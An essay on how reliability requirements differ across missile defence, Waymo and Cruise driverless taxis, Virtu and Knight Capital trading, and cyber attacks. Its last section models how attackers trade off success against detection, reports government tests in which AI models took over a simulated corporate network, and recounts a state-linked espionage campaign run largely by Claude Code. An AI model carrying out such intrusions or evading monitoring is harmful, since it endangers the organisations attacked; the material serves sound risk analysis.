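In January 2025, President Trump ordered a much larger American missile shield, now called Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in orbit that hit missiles soon after launch. Hitting a missile before it releases its warheads and decoys avoids one of the main causes of several interceptors failing together. But the interceptors circle the Earth, so only a few are within reach of a given launch site at any moment. A panel of the American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that countering even one North Korean long-range missile this way could take more than a thousand interceptors in orbit. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to stop one or two such missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. More reliable interceptors would reduce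 the number assigned to each missile, but most of those in orbit would still be out of range at any moment. A rival that launched twice as many missiles at once from the same area would force the defender to put roughly twice as many interceptors in orbit.

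## Driverless cars

A self-driving car saves almost no labour if an attentive person still has to sit in it and watch. Once it can travel safely with nobody at the wheel, its owner can run it as a taxi without paying a driver. This makes driverless cars the clearest civilian test of a supervision threshold. Unlike with guided shells, there is also no opponent trying to make the cars fail.

In early 2026 Tesla charged American car owners $99 a month for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner keeps watching the road. For someone who drives an hour a day, that is about $3 an hour, far less than employing a driver. Tesla also opened a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. In January 2026 it began giving some rides without an employee in the car.

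Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, the leading driverless taxi service in the United States, which belongs to Google's parent company. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that other operators publish little or nothing about how far their driverless cars travel. Without mileage, outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

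### Miles, trips and lifetimes

A driverless car's reliability looks very different when measured per mile, per trip or per lifetime of driving. Waymo's rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo (2026) equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, or about 880,000 miles each. The crash rates below come from Waymo's safety page, and the human rates are for the same areas.

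| Type of failure | Miles per failure | Trips per failure | Failures per driving lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure, at 99.9% reliability per mile | 1,000 | 235 | 880 |
| Waymo car stops for remote help | 204 | 48 | 4,300 |
| Injury crash, human driver | 265,000 | 62,000 | 3.3 |
| Injury crash, Waymo | 1.5 million | 350,000 | 0.6 |
| Crash with serious injury or death, human driver | 4.7 million | 1.1 million | 0.19 |
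| Crash with serious injury or death, Waymo | 90 million | 21 million | 0.01 |

If every failure were an injury crash, a car with 99.9 percent reliability per mile would injure people 265 times as often as human drivers do. Human drivers avoid serious crashes on 99.99998 percent of miles, and Waymo's cars do so on about 99.999999 percent. Over a lifetime of driving, the chance of never being in a serious crash would be 83 percent at the human rate and 99 percent at Waymo's.

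Waymo's cars stop for remote help about five times per 1,000 miles, so by this measure they are about 99.5 percent reliable per mile, short of 99.9 percent. The service can tolerate this because a stop usually causes only a short delay.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, calls the route from demonstration to product a "march of nines". In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only its first nine, and that every further nine takes the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. After a flawless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014, he thought a product was close. He blames the long delay that followed on the severe consequences of failure.

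This is an engineer's recollection, and he was unsure how many nines Tesla had gained. It is also fairly optimistic to assume that each nine takes the same effort, since Google warns that the cost can rise steeply.

Even if each reliability gain takes the same effort, the gains differ in value. Suppose a taxi driver costs $24 an hour and the taxi averages 12 miles an hour, so the driver costs $2 a mile. Suppose also that an attentive driver prevents every crash the car would otherwise cause, and that each crash would cost the firm $200,000.

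| Reliability per mile | Crash cost per mile without a driver | Cheaper choice | Saving per mile from removing the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | $200 | Keep the driver | None |
| 99.99% | $20 | Keep the driver | None |
| 99.999% | $2 | Either | None |
| 99.9999% | $0.20 | Remove the driver | $1.80 |
| 99.99999% | $0.02 | Remove the driver | $1.98 |

If each added nine of reliability takes two years, a firm that starts with a 90 percent reliable demonstration needs eight years to reach five nines (99.999 percent). It saves no wages during that time. The sixth nine brings nine tenths of the possible saving, and the seventh adds 18 cents a mile. The value function has a kink at five nines, as it does wherever review stops paying for itself.

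Patel suggested that other uses of AI might advance faster, because developers of self-driving cars spent much of the decade on basic perception and common sense that newer models already have. Karpathy was not convinced that these models provide so much without further work, but he agreed that software spreads more easily than self-driving cars, since each additional car has to be built.

### Crash rates against human drivers

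Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, and human crashes from police records in the same counties. It leaves freeways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The following totals are calculated from the differences it published between its cars and human drivers.

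| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals here are calculated from Waymo's crash counts alone, with the human rates taken as exact. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent. Waymo's cars have been less successful at avoiding rear-end collisions. Injury crashes of this kind were only 48 percent below the human rate by June 2026.

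Teoh and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. They read the accounts of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 3 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

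About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so beating them doesn't show that the cars match a careful driver. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited in Quartz (2026). Within those limits, two methods with different weaknesses both indicate that the cars crash much less often than people do.

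### Counting to 275 million

Deaths are much harder to compare because they are rare. The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is no deadlier than the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed more than 12 years to cover the full distance.

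Waymo was within 4 million miles of that figure at the end of June 2026. It had reported driving over 4 million miles a week in March, so it will have passed 275 million in July. But its cars have not gone that distance without a death. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. The calculation counts deaths regardless of fault, and each one raises the mileage required.

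| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed against 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed against 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo's safety page combines deaths and serious injuries in one category, with about three crashes in total, so the fleet belongs in one of the last three rows. If one of those crashes was fatal, its 271 million miles would be enough for the comparison with the city-street rate but far too few for the comparison with the national average. If two or three were fatal, the miles would be too few for either comparison.

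Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers can take far longer than showing that they are as safe. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles of driving to demonstrate a 20 percent lower death rate. Waymo's cars in California each cover about 1,200 miles a week, so a fleet of 20,000 would need about four years. A larger improvement would take less time to demonstrate.

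In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, the engineer Phil Koopman called RAND's calculation dated and pointed to later work on how it falls short as proof of acceptable safety. One difficulty is that Waymo keeps changing its software and adding cities, so the miles are not repeated trials of one system under constant conditions. A new release could introduce a fault that the previous 271 million miles could not have revealed.

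### Six years without the driver

Removing the driver does not seem to have been enough to make use jump. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but its cars drove only 74,000 miles without a driver that year.

| Date | Driverless miles to date | Size of the service |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 million | 10,000 rides a week (May) |
| Early 2025 | 56.7 million (January) | 250,000 rides a week (April) |
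| September 2025 | 127 million | |
| March 2026 | Over 220 million | |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | |
| Autumn 2026 | | 14 cities and about 4,000 cars; 357,000 rides a week in California alone (September) |

Total mileage has doubled about every seven or eight months since January 2025, which is fast but not sudden. The early mileage comes from Waymo (2023), the September 2025 figure from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), the national ride counts from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, and the number of cities from Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

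Waymo's recent ridership growth also came without a measurable gain in safety relative to human drivers. The company reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes at about 170 million, 220 million and 271 million cumulative miles, so the last 100 million miles were about as safe, by this comparison, as the earlier ones. The software may have improved while the cars moved into harder areas, but a rising crash-free rate cannot explain why ridership grew when it did.

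Cars, money and permits explain more of the growth in driverless rides than reliability gains do. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. At September's rate, each car gave at most about 24 rides a day, so a large increase in rides requires more cars. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the planned fleet would be five times as large as in October 2026, and that Waymo has borrowed $5 billion to help pay for the expansion. If Waymo succeeds, use could grow fivefold without another nine of reliability.

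In August 2026, California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties, up from five in its previous filing. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles across five cities within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Restrictions on where the cars drive may reduce use. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September as freeway access returned.

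Demand may be starting to limit the service too. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's mileage in California rose 18 percent while its rides fell 3 percent, and the share of miles without a passenger rose from 41 to 48 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, though cars preparing for new areas could also explain some of the empty miles. The firm still pays for energy and wear on those miles, but no longer for a driver.

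### How many cars one helper can look after

Karpathy objects that companies have only moved the person out of sight, from the car to remote assistance centres, though he said he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system. Whether the objection matters economically depends on how many cars each remote helper can look after.

Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter of 2026, or about 73 an hour. If each stop took a remote assistant five minutes, an average of six assistants would be busy at any time, serving more than 2,100 cars. Actual staffing has to be higher, because requests bunch together and passengers can't wait long. Waymo told a US senator in a February 2026 letter that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

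At $24 an hour, one helper for 43 cars costs about 5 cents a mile, compared with $2 for a driver in each car. Even if the true ratio were one helper to ten cars, the wage cost per mile would be 90% lower than with drivers. These figures leave out the people who clean, charge and recover the cars, so the saving in total labour is smaller.

Not every service has achieved such a ratio. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, including staff who were not remote assistants. Cruise's chief executive said the company had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

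Requests per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters of 2026, so Waymo will need more helpers as it drives more miles. Helpers can also be overwhelmed when one event affects many cars at once. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many cars requested confirmation at the same time. Responses slowed, cars blocked streets and Waymo suspended the service. The ratio of helpers to cars that works on an ordinary day is therefore a poor guide to how many helpers a city needs in an emergency.

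### One crash in October 2023

Whether regulators and the public accept driverless cars depends on single crashes as well as on crash rates. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that the backlash from a crash could stop the whole industry. That has not happened, but Teoh and colleagues name two crashes that helped shut down individual programmes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged one.

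Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that the footage it saw ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown the full video.

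On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide within days. In 2024 it admitted filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

Cruise's driverless service shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, even though one more crash would hardly have changed the company's estimated crash rate. The dragging was more informative than an ordinary collision because every car ran the same software, and Cruise had to recall all 950. The dispute over the video also gave regulators a reason to doubt what else the company told them. It isn't possible to say how much of the penalty was for the crash rather than the disclosure. A Waymo car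 later hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, which led to a federal investigation. Waymo's service has continued to grow since then, but the child's injuries were minor.

The risk of losing its permit gives a firm a financial reason to keep the driver until its cars are safer. In the earlier example, a firm that counts only $200,000 per crash would remove the driver at one injury crash per 100,000 miles, even though its cars would still injure people more than twice as often as human drivers do. Suppose that one injury crash in 10,000 also destroys a $10 billion business. This adds $1 million to the average cost of a crash and moves the break-even point to one injury crash per 600,000 miles. That is safer than human drivers, and Waymo has already achieved at least that level of safety.

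Good safety statistics may make such a collapse less likely. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the insurance institute's result a key milestone for earning public trust. But people may react to the number of serious crashes they hear about rather than the rate per mile. At Waymo's current crash rate and mileage per car, 4,000 cars would have about three crashes a year that cause serious injury or death, and 20,000 would have about 14. To keep the number at three as it expands to 20,000 cars, Waymo would have to cut its crash rate about fivefold, a reliability gain of 0.7 nines.

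## Automated trading

A trading firm can lose money on nearly half its trades and still make a profit almost every day, whereas a driverless taxi firm can lose its permit after one crash. The trading firm's software, however, has to send the intended orders far more reliably than its forecasts pick profitable trades. In 2012 a software fault cost Knight Capital, an American broker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

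### Right 51 percent of the time

Suppose a trader places n independent bets a day, each of which wins $1 with probability p and otherwise loses $1. The expected daily profit is n(2p − 1) dollars. When p is close to one half, the standard deviation of that profit, which measures how much it varies by chance, is about √n dollars. With 10,000 bets at p = 0.51, the expected profit is $200 and the standard deviation is $100. The trader loses money only when profit falls more than two standard deviations below its expected value, so about 97.7 percent of days are profitable.

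| Share of bets won | Expected profit on 10,000 bets | Chance of a profitable day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | About 50% |
| 50.5% | $100 | 84% |
| 51% | $200 | 97.7% |
| 52% | $400 | 99.997% |
| 90% | $8,000 | Practically 100% |
| 99.9% | $9,980 | Practically 100% |

A losing bet cancels only one winning bet, so the break-even reliability is 50 percent, compared with 98 percent in the earlier example, where a failure cancelled fifty successes. Above break-even, expected profit rises linearly with reliability, so it doubles between 51 and 52 percent but grows by only a quarter between 90 and 99.9 percent. The chance of a profitable day rises steeply, almost entirely between 50 and 52 percent.

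Virtu Financial is a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell the same assets all day and earns the small difference between its two prices. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014) reported one losing day in 1,278 trading days between January 2009 and February 2014. A trader who won 51 percent of equal, independent bets would need about 25,000 bets a day to match that record.

Virtu was making far more trades than that, about 3.2 million a day in early 2014, but its win rate was lower. It reported that 49.6 percent of its trades were not profitable, so 50.4 percent were. Its chief executive, Doug Cifu, put the win rate at around 51 to 52 percent (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021, *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*). At 50.4 percent, Virtu would need about 156,000 equal, independent bets a day to have one losing day in 1,278. With 3.2 million such bets a day,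 it would practically never have a losing day.

The win rate also doesn't measure the size of the wins and losses. A trader who wins $1.10 on 49 percent of bets and loses $1 on the rest still makes money. Virtu's 2013 trading income, after trading costs, averaged about $1.6 million per trading day, or roughly 50 cents a trade at its early 2014 volume.

### The day Virtu lost money

Bloomberg's *Virtu Never Loses (Well, Almost Never)* attributes Virtu's one losing day to a missed special dividend on a stock, which threw off the firm's pricing model and led to a loss of at least $1 million. Virtu's daily income also suggests that the loss wasn't bad luck. It was at least $500,000 on every other day in the period, and most often between $1.3 million and $1.5 million. If an unlucky run of trades had caused the loss, there should also have been days with a small profit.

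The wrong input affected many trades at once, and averaging does not protect against a shared cause of failure. Even a very weak correlation between bets can greatly reduce the chance of a profitable day. If every pair of bets has a correlation of 0.001, a trader who makes 10,000 bets a day, each with a 51 percent chance of winning, makes a profit on only about 73 percent of days. Adding more bets would raise that to at most about 74 percent.

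Virtu therefore tries to remove the most obvious link, the direction of the market. It limits the size of its positions and hedges them, for example by selling a closely related asset soon after buying one, so the outcome of each trade depends less on whether prices in general rise or fall that day.

Software errors are a separate problem. If Virtu's software mishandled one trade in a thousand, it would make 3,200 errors a day, and at an average cost of $500 each, these would wipe out the day's income. One of its safeguards is an automatic monitor called the Watcher. While Bloomberg's reporter was on the trading floor, the Watcher issued an alert because an exchange had not confirmed within five seconds that it had cancelled a $1 million currency order. The confirmation came two seconds later.

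### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. Its customers' orders went through a router called SMARS, which split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. The following account comes from the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

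The fault originated in the code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in SMARS. In 2005 Knight moved the part of that code that counted how many shares of a parent order had been bought or sold and signalled Power Peg to stop. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers meant to replace Power Peg with new code, which reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician forgot to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require anyone to check the installation, and nobody noticed that the server had been missed.

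The programme began on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer detected when a parent order was complete. While trying to find the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which gave all eight the same fault.

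In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short. Getting out of them cost more than $460 million, or about $2.2 million per customer order. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading and the price moved by over 10 percent. As a result, other investors got better or worse prices, depending on whether they were buying or selling.

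Five days later, Knight raised $400 million from investors. Knight Capital Group (2012) said the loss had caused a crisis of confidence that, without the money, could have threatened its ability to keep operating. The investors received a 73 percent stake, according to HousingWire. In December, Knight agreed to merge with Getco, a rival that had taken part in the rescue, in a deal that CNNMoney (2012) valued at $1.4 billion. Virtu agreed to buy the combined firm, KCG, in 2017 for about $1.4 billion in cash, according to Reuters' *High-Speed Trading Firm Virtu Financial Is Buying Rival KCG* (2017).

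A firm can't use gains on other trades to make up for a loss that puts it out of business, so it has to avoid such a loss every trading day. If the chance of a ruinous software failure is one in 1,000 each day, the firm has an 8 percent chance of lasting ten years. At one in 10,000, it has a 78 percent chance. A firm may therefore need to win only 51 percent of its trades but need software that is more than 99.99 percent reliable each day.

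### Limits that cap the loss

The other way to protect the firm is to make a failure cheaper. Suppose each successful software release earns a firm $100,000 and a faulty one costs it $460 million. One failure then cancels 4,600 successes, so releases must be at least 99.98 percent reliable to break even. If an automatic limit stopped trading after a $10 million loss, about what Knight lost per minute on average, a failure would cancel only 100 successes. The break-even reliability would fall to 99.01 percent, a reduction of about 1.7 nines.

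Much of the limit's benefit would be lost, however, if it failed one time in ten when the firm needed it. A faulty release would then cost $55 million on average, and the break-even reliability would be 99.82 percent.

The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. At the average rate that morning, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool depended on people watching it, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from.

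American rules already required better controls. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and most of it had applied since July 2011. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders above preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must also review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

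Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, but they had mostly listed its existing controls and checked that these worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Ten months before the disaster, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule.

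Automatic limits also stop trading when nothing is wrong. Virtu's system freezes any strategy whose revenue falls outside preset limits, and the company accepts that this may reduce its profits when markets are unusually volatile. A firm that makes many small gains loses little this way. In 2013, a false alarm that stopped all of Virtu's trading for a day would have cost it about $1.6 million, the amount Knight lost in roughly nine seconds.

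### Races won by five microseconds

In some trades, the first firm to act takes everything. When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers at the old price may remain on others for an instant. Fast traders try to take these outdated offers before the firms that posted them can cancel. Exchanges process messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

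Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade, because those attempts don't change the list of offers. Aquilina and colleagues used a British regulator's legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including those from failed attempts. Their data contain about 2.2 billion messages, covering 350 large companies over 43 trading days in late 2015. They counted a race when at least two traders went for the same offer at almost the same time and at least one succeeded and one failed.

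| | What Aquilina and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) |
| Median winning margin | 46 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Share of races won by the top three firms | About 55% |
| Share of races won by the top six firms | 82% |

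In a single race, arriving a microsecond earlier can be worth the whole £2. This jump in value largely disappears over many races because no firm is always fastest. The second most successful firm won 18 percent of FTSE 100 races and was the first loser in another 27 percent. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's but won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

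A small gain in speed can still bring a firm a large reward. If the second firm had become 46 microseconds faster while its rivals had not sped up, and if its defeats were typical, it would have won about half the races in which it had been the first loser. Its share would have risen from 18 to about 31 percent. Investors would have gained very little, because without the improvement another firm would have taken the same outdated offers only a few microseconds later.

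Races make trading more expensive for other investors. A firm that posts offers expects to lose money on the outdated ones, so it charges more on all of them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut this cost of trading by 17 percent, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. Exchanges could remove the advantage of being a few microseconds faster by collecting orders over a short interval and processing them together.

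This is an effect of speed, an advantage that disappears once rivals catch up. Greater reliability would not have the same result. If a firm wins a fixed share of the races in which its system works, raising reliability from 90 to 99.9 percent brings 11 percent more wins, whether or not its rivals become more reliable too.

Speed and reliability can also conflict. A firm whose safety check delays each order by 10 microseconds would lose many close races, so firms have a reason to keep checks short. A rule that imposes the same check on everyone removes much of this disadvantage. Exchanges can instead run checks themselves after messages arrive, so that no firm can gain by skipping them. The London exchange already does some of its risk checks at this point.

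### Many firms, one mistake

The race data also show that trading firms often do the same thing at the same time. An average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, because different firms' programs were responding to the same news. If messages had reached the exchange at random, it would have had at most about four apparent races a day. In a race, these simultaneous responses only determine which firm gets the £2, but they become dangerous when the programs share a mistake.

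Suppose 20 firms each use a trading model that fails badly on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more firms fail on the same day about once in 21 years. If all 20 use the same model and a single fault causes its failures, they all fail together about once in four years. Each firm's reliability is 99.9 percent a day in both cases, so a regulator who looked at the firms one by one would not see the difference.

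The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way during a crisis, making price swings worse.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI traders can make the same mistakes without copying one another. In 2025 the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets in which trading programs learned by trial and error. Although the programs could not communicate, they came to trade less aggressively than competition would normally force them to, and so earned higher profits. In some of the markets, this happened because the programs shared a flaw in how they learned. After a few unlucky losses, they stopped using aggressive strategies that would have been profitable in the long run. These were simple programs in an artificial market, so the result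 may not apply to the AI systems that firms use.

Automatic limits offer less protection when many firms make the same mistake. When one market maker stops trading, others continue to buy and sell, and investors hardly notice. If most market makers stop at once, each caps its own loss, but investors who need to sell may find few buyers, and prices can fall further. Limits that force firms to sell their holdings can do more harm, because each sale pushes the price down and may trigger another firm's limit.

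## Cyber attack and defence

How reliable an attacker's tools have to be depends mainly on how much the attacker loses when they fail. Most failed computer attacks do the attacker almost no harm, unlike the software failure that nearly ruined Knight Capital. A criminal can send a million fraudulent emails and ignore the ones that don't work, but a spy inside a government network may lose months of work the first time an administrator notices something odd.

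### Many targets and free failures

Suppose an attacker tries the same method on 100,000 targets and loses nothing when an attempt fails. The expected number of break-ins is 100 at a success rate of 0.1 percent, 10,000 at 10 percent, 90,000 at 90 percent and 99,900 at 99.9 percent. Even a very low success rate does some harm, and the harm grows in proportion to the rate. Going from 90 to 99.9 percent, a gain of two nines, adds 9,900 break-ins, about as many as the attacker gets at 10 percent.

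### Success before detection

Now suppose the attacker has one target and can try repeatedly. Each try succeeds with probability p. With probability d, the defender detects it and shuts the attacker out for good. Otherwise, the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding on the first try is p, on the second (1 − p − d)p, on the third (1 − p − d)²p, and so on. These add up to p/(p + d), the attacker's overall chance of success.

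A system with a 10 percent chance of success (p = 0.1) and a 1 percent chance of detection (d = 0.01) on each try succeeds before it is detected 91 percent of the time. A more skilled but noisier system, with p = 0.9 and d = 0.1, does so 90 percent of the time. The first system takes about nine tries on average and the second takes one, but the chance of eventual success depends only on the ratio of p to d. Halving the chance of detection therefore helps the attacker as much as doubling the chance of success on each try.

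A similar ratio applies to a campaign against many targets if one detection ends it, for example because the software's maker then fixes the flaw everywhere. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of exposing the flaw, the attacker gets about 100 attempts. The attacker would then break into about 10 targets at a 10 percent success rate, 90 at 90 percent and 100 at 99.9 percent.

Taking over a network usually requires many steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them before anyone notices. The table shows the chance of completing 32 steps if the attacker can retry a failed step and only failures attract attention.

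| Success per try | Defender notices no failures | Notices 1 in 100 | Notices 1 in 10 | Notices every failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 6% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 90% | 100% | 97% | 70% | 3% |
| 99% | 100% | 99.7% | 97% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 100% | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

How much an attacker gains from a more reliable system depends on how well the defender monitors for failures. In a 32-step attack where failed steps can be retried, better reliability only saves time if nobody is watching. A system that succeeds on 10 percent of its tries needs about 320 tries to finish, and one that succeeds on 90 percent needs about 36. If the defender notices every failure, a single failure ends the attack, and raising reliability from 90 to 99.9 percent takes the attacker from almost certain failure to almost certain success. Monitoring that catches one failure in ten stops nearly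 every attack by the 10 percent system but only 3 percent of attacks by a 99 percent system, because the more reliable system makes few mistakes to notice.

### Thirty-two steps with nobody watching

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, has run an exercise similar to the first column of the table. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The results come from two AISI publications from spring 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

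| Model | Average steps completed | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | | 6 of 10 |

Mythos Preview completed only 38 percent more steps than Opus 4.6 on average, but it took over the network in three of ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 never did. The newer version of Mythos Preview took over the same network in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second exercise, on a network that includes industrial equipment, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes are consistent with a true rate of 7 to 65 percent and six with 26 to 88 percent, so luck could explain the difference between the two versions on the first network.

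Mythos Preview was far more reliable on separate tasks than on the whole attack. AISI's six longest narrow tasks would each take an expert eight hours or more, and the model solved all of them every time. But even the newer version failed to take over the first network in four attempts out of ten.

An attacker who goes undetected can try again after a failure. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full-length run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At that price, a takeover would cost $283 on average at a 30 percent success rate and $142 at 60 percent. Other models may cost more per run, but few attackers would find such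 sums prohibitive.

Real networks often have people and software looking for intruders. AISI's exercise included neither and did not penalise models for setting off alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. A model with 90 percent reliability per step would always finish in the table's first column and almost never in its last, so the exercise leaves out the condition that matters most.

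Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known flaw. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. That is a small leap by AI Impacts' measure, which counts a leap as large if it equals ten years or more of past progress. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, was modestly better. On one set of end-to-end attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

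### A spying campaign with unreliable results

Attackers were using much weaker models before any of these tests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. If a handful means five, the success rate was about one in six.

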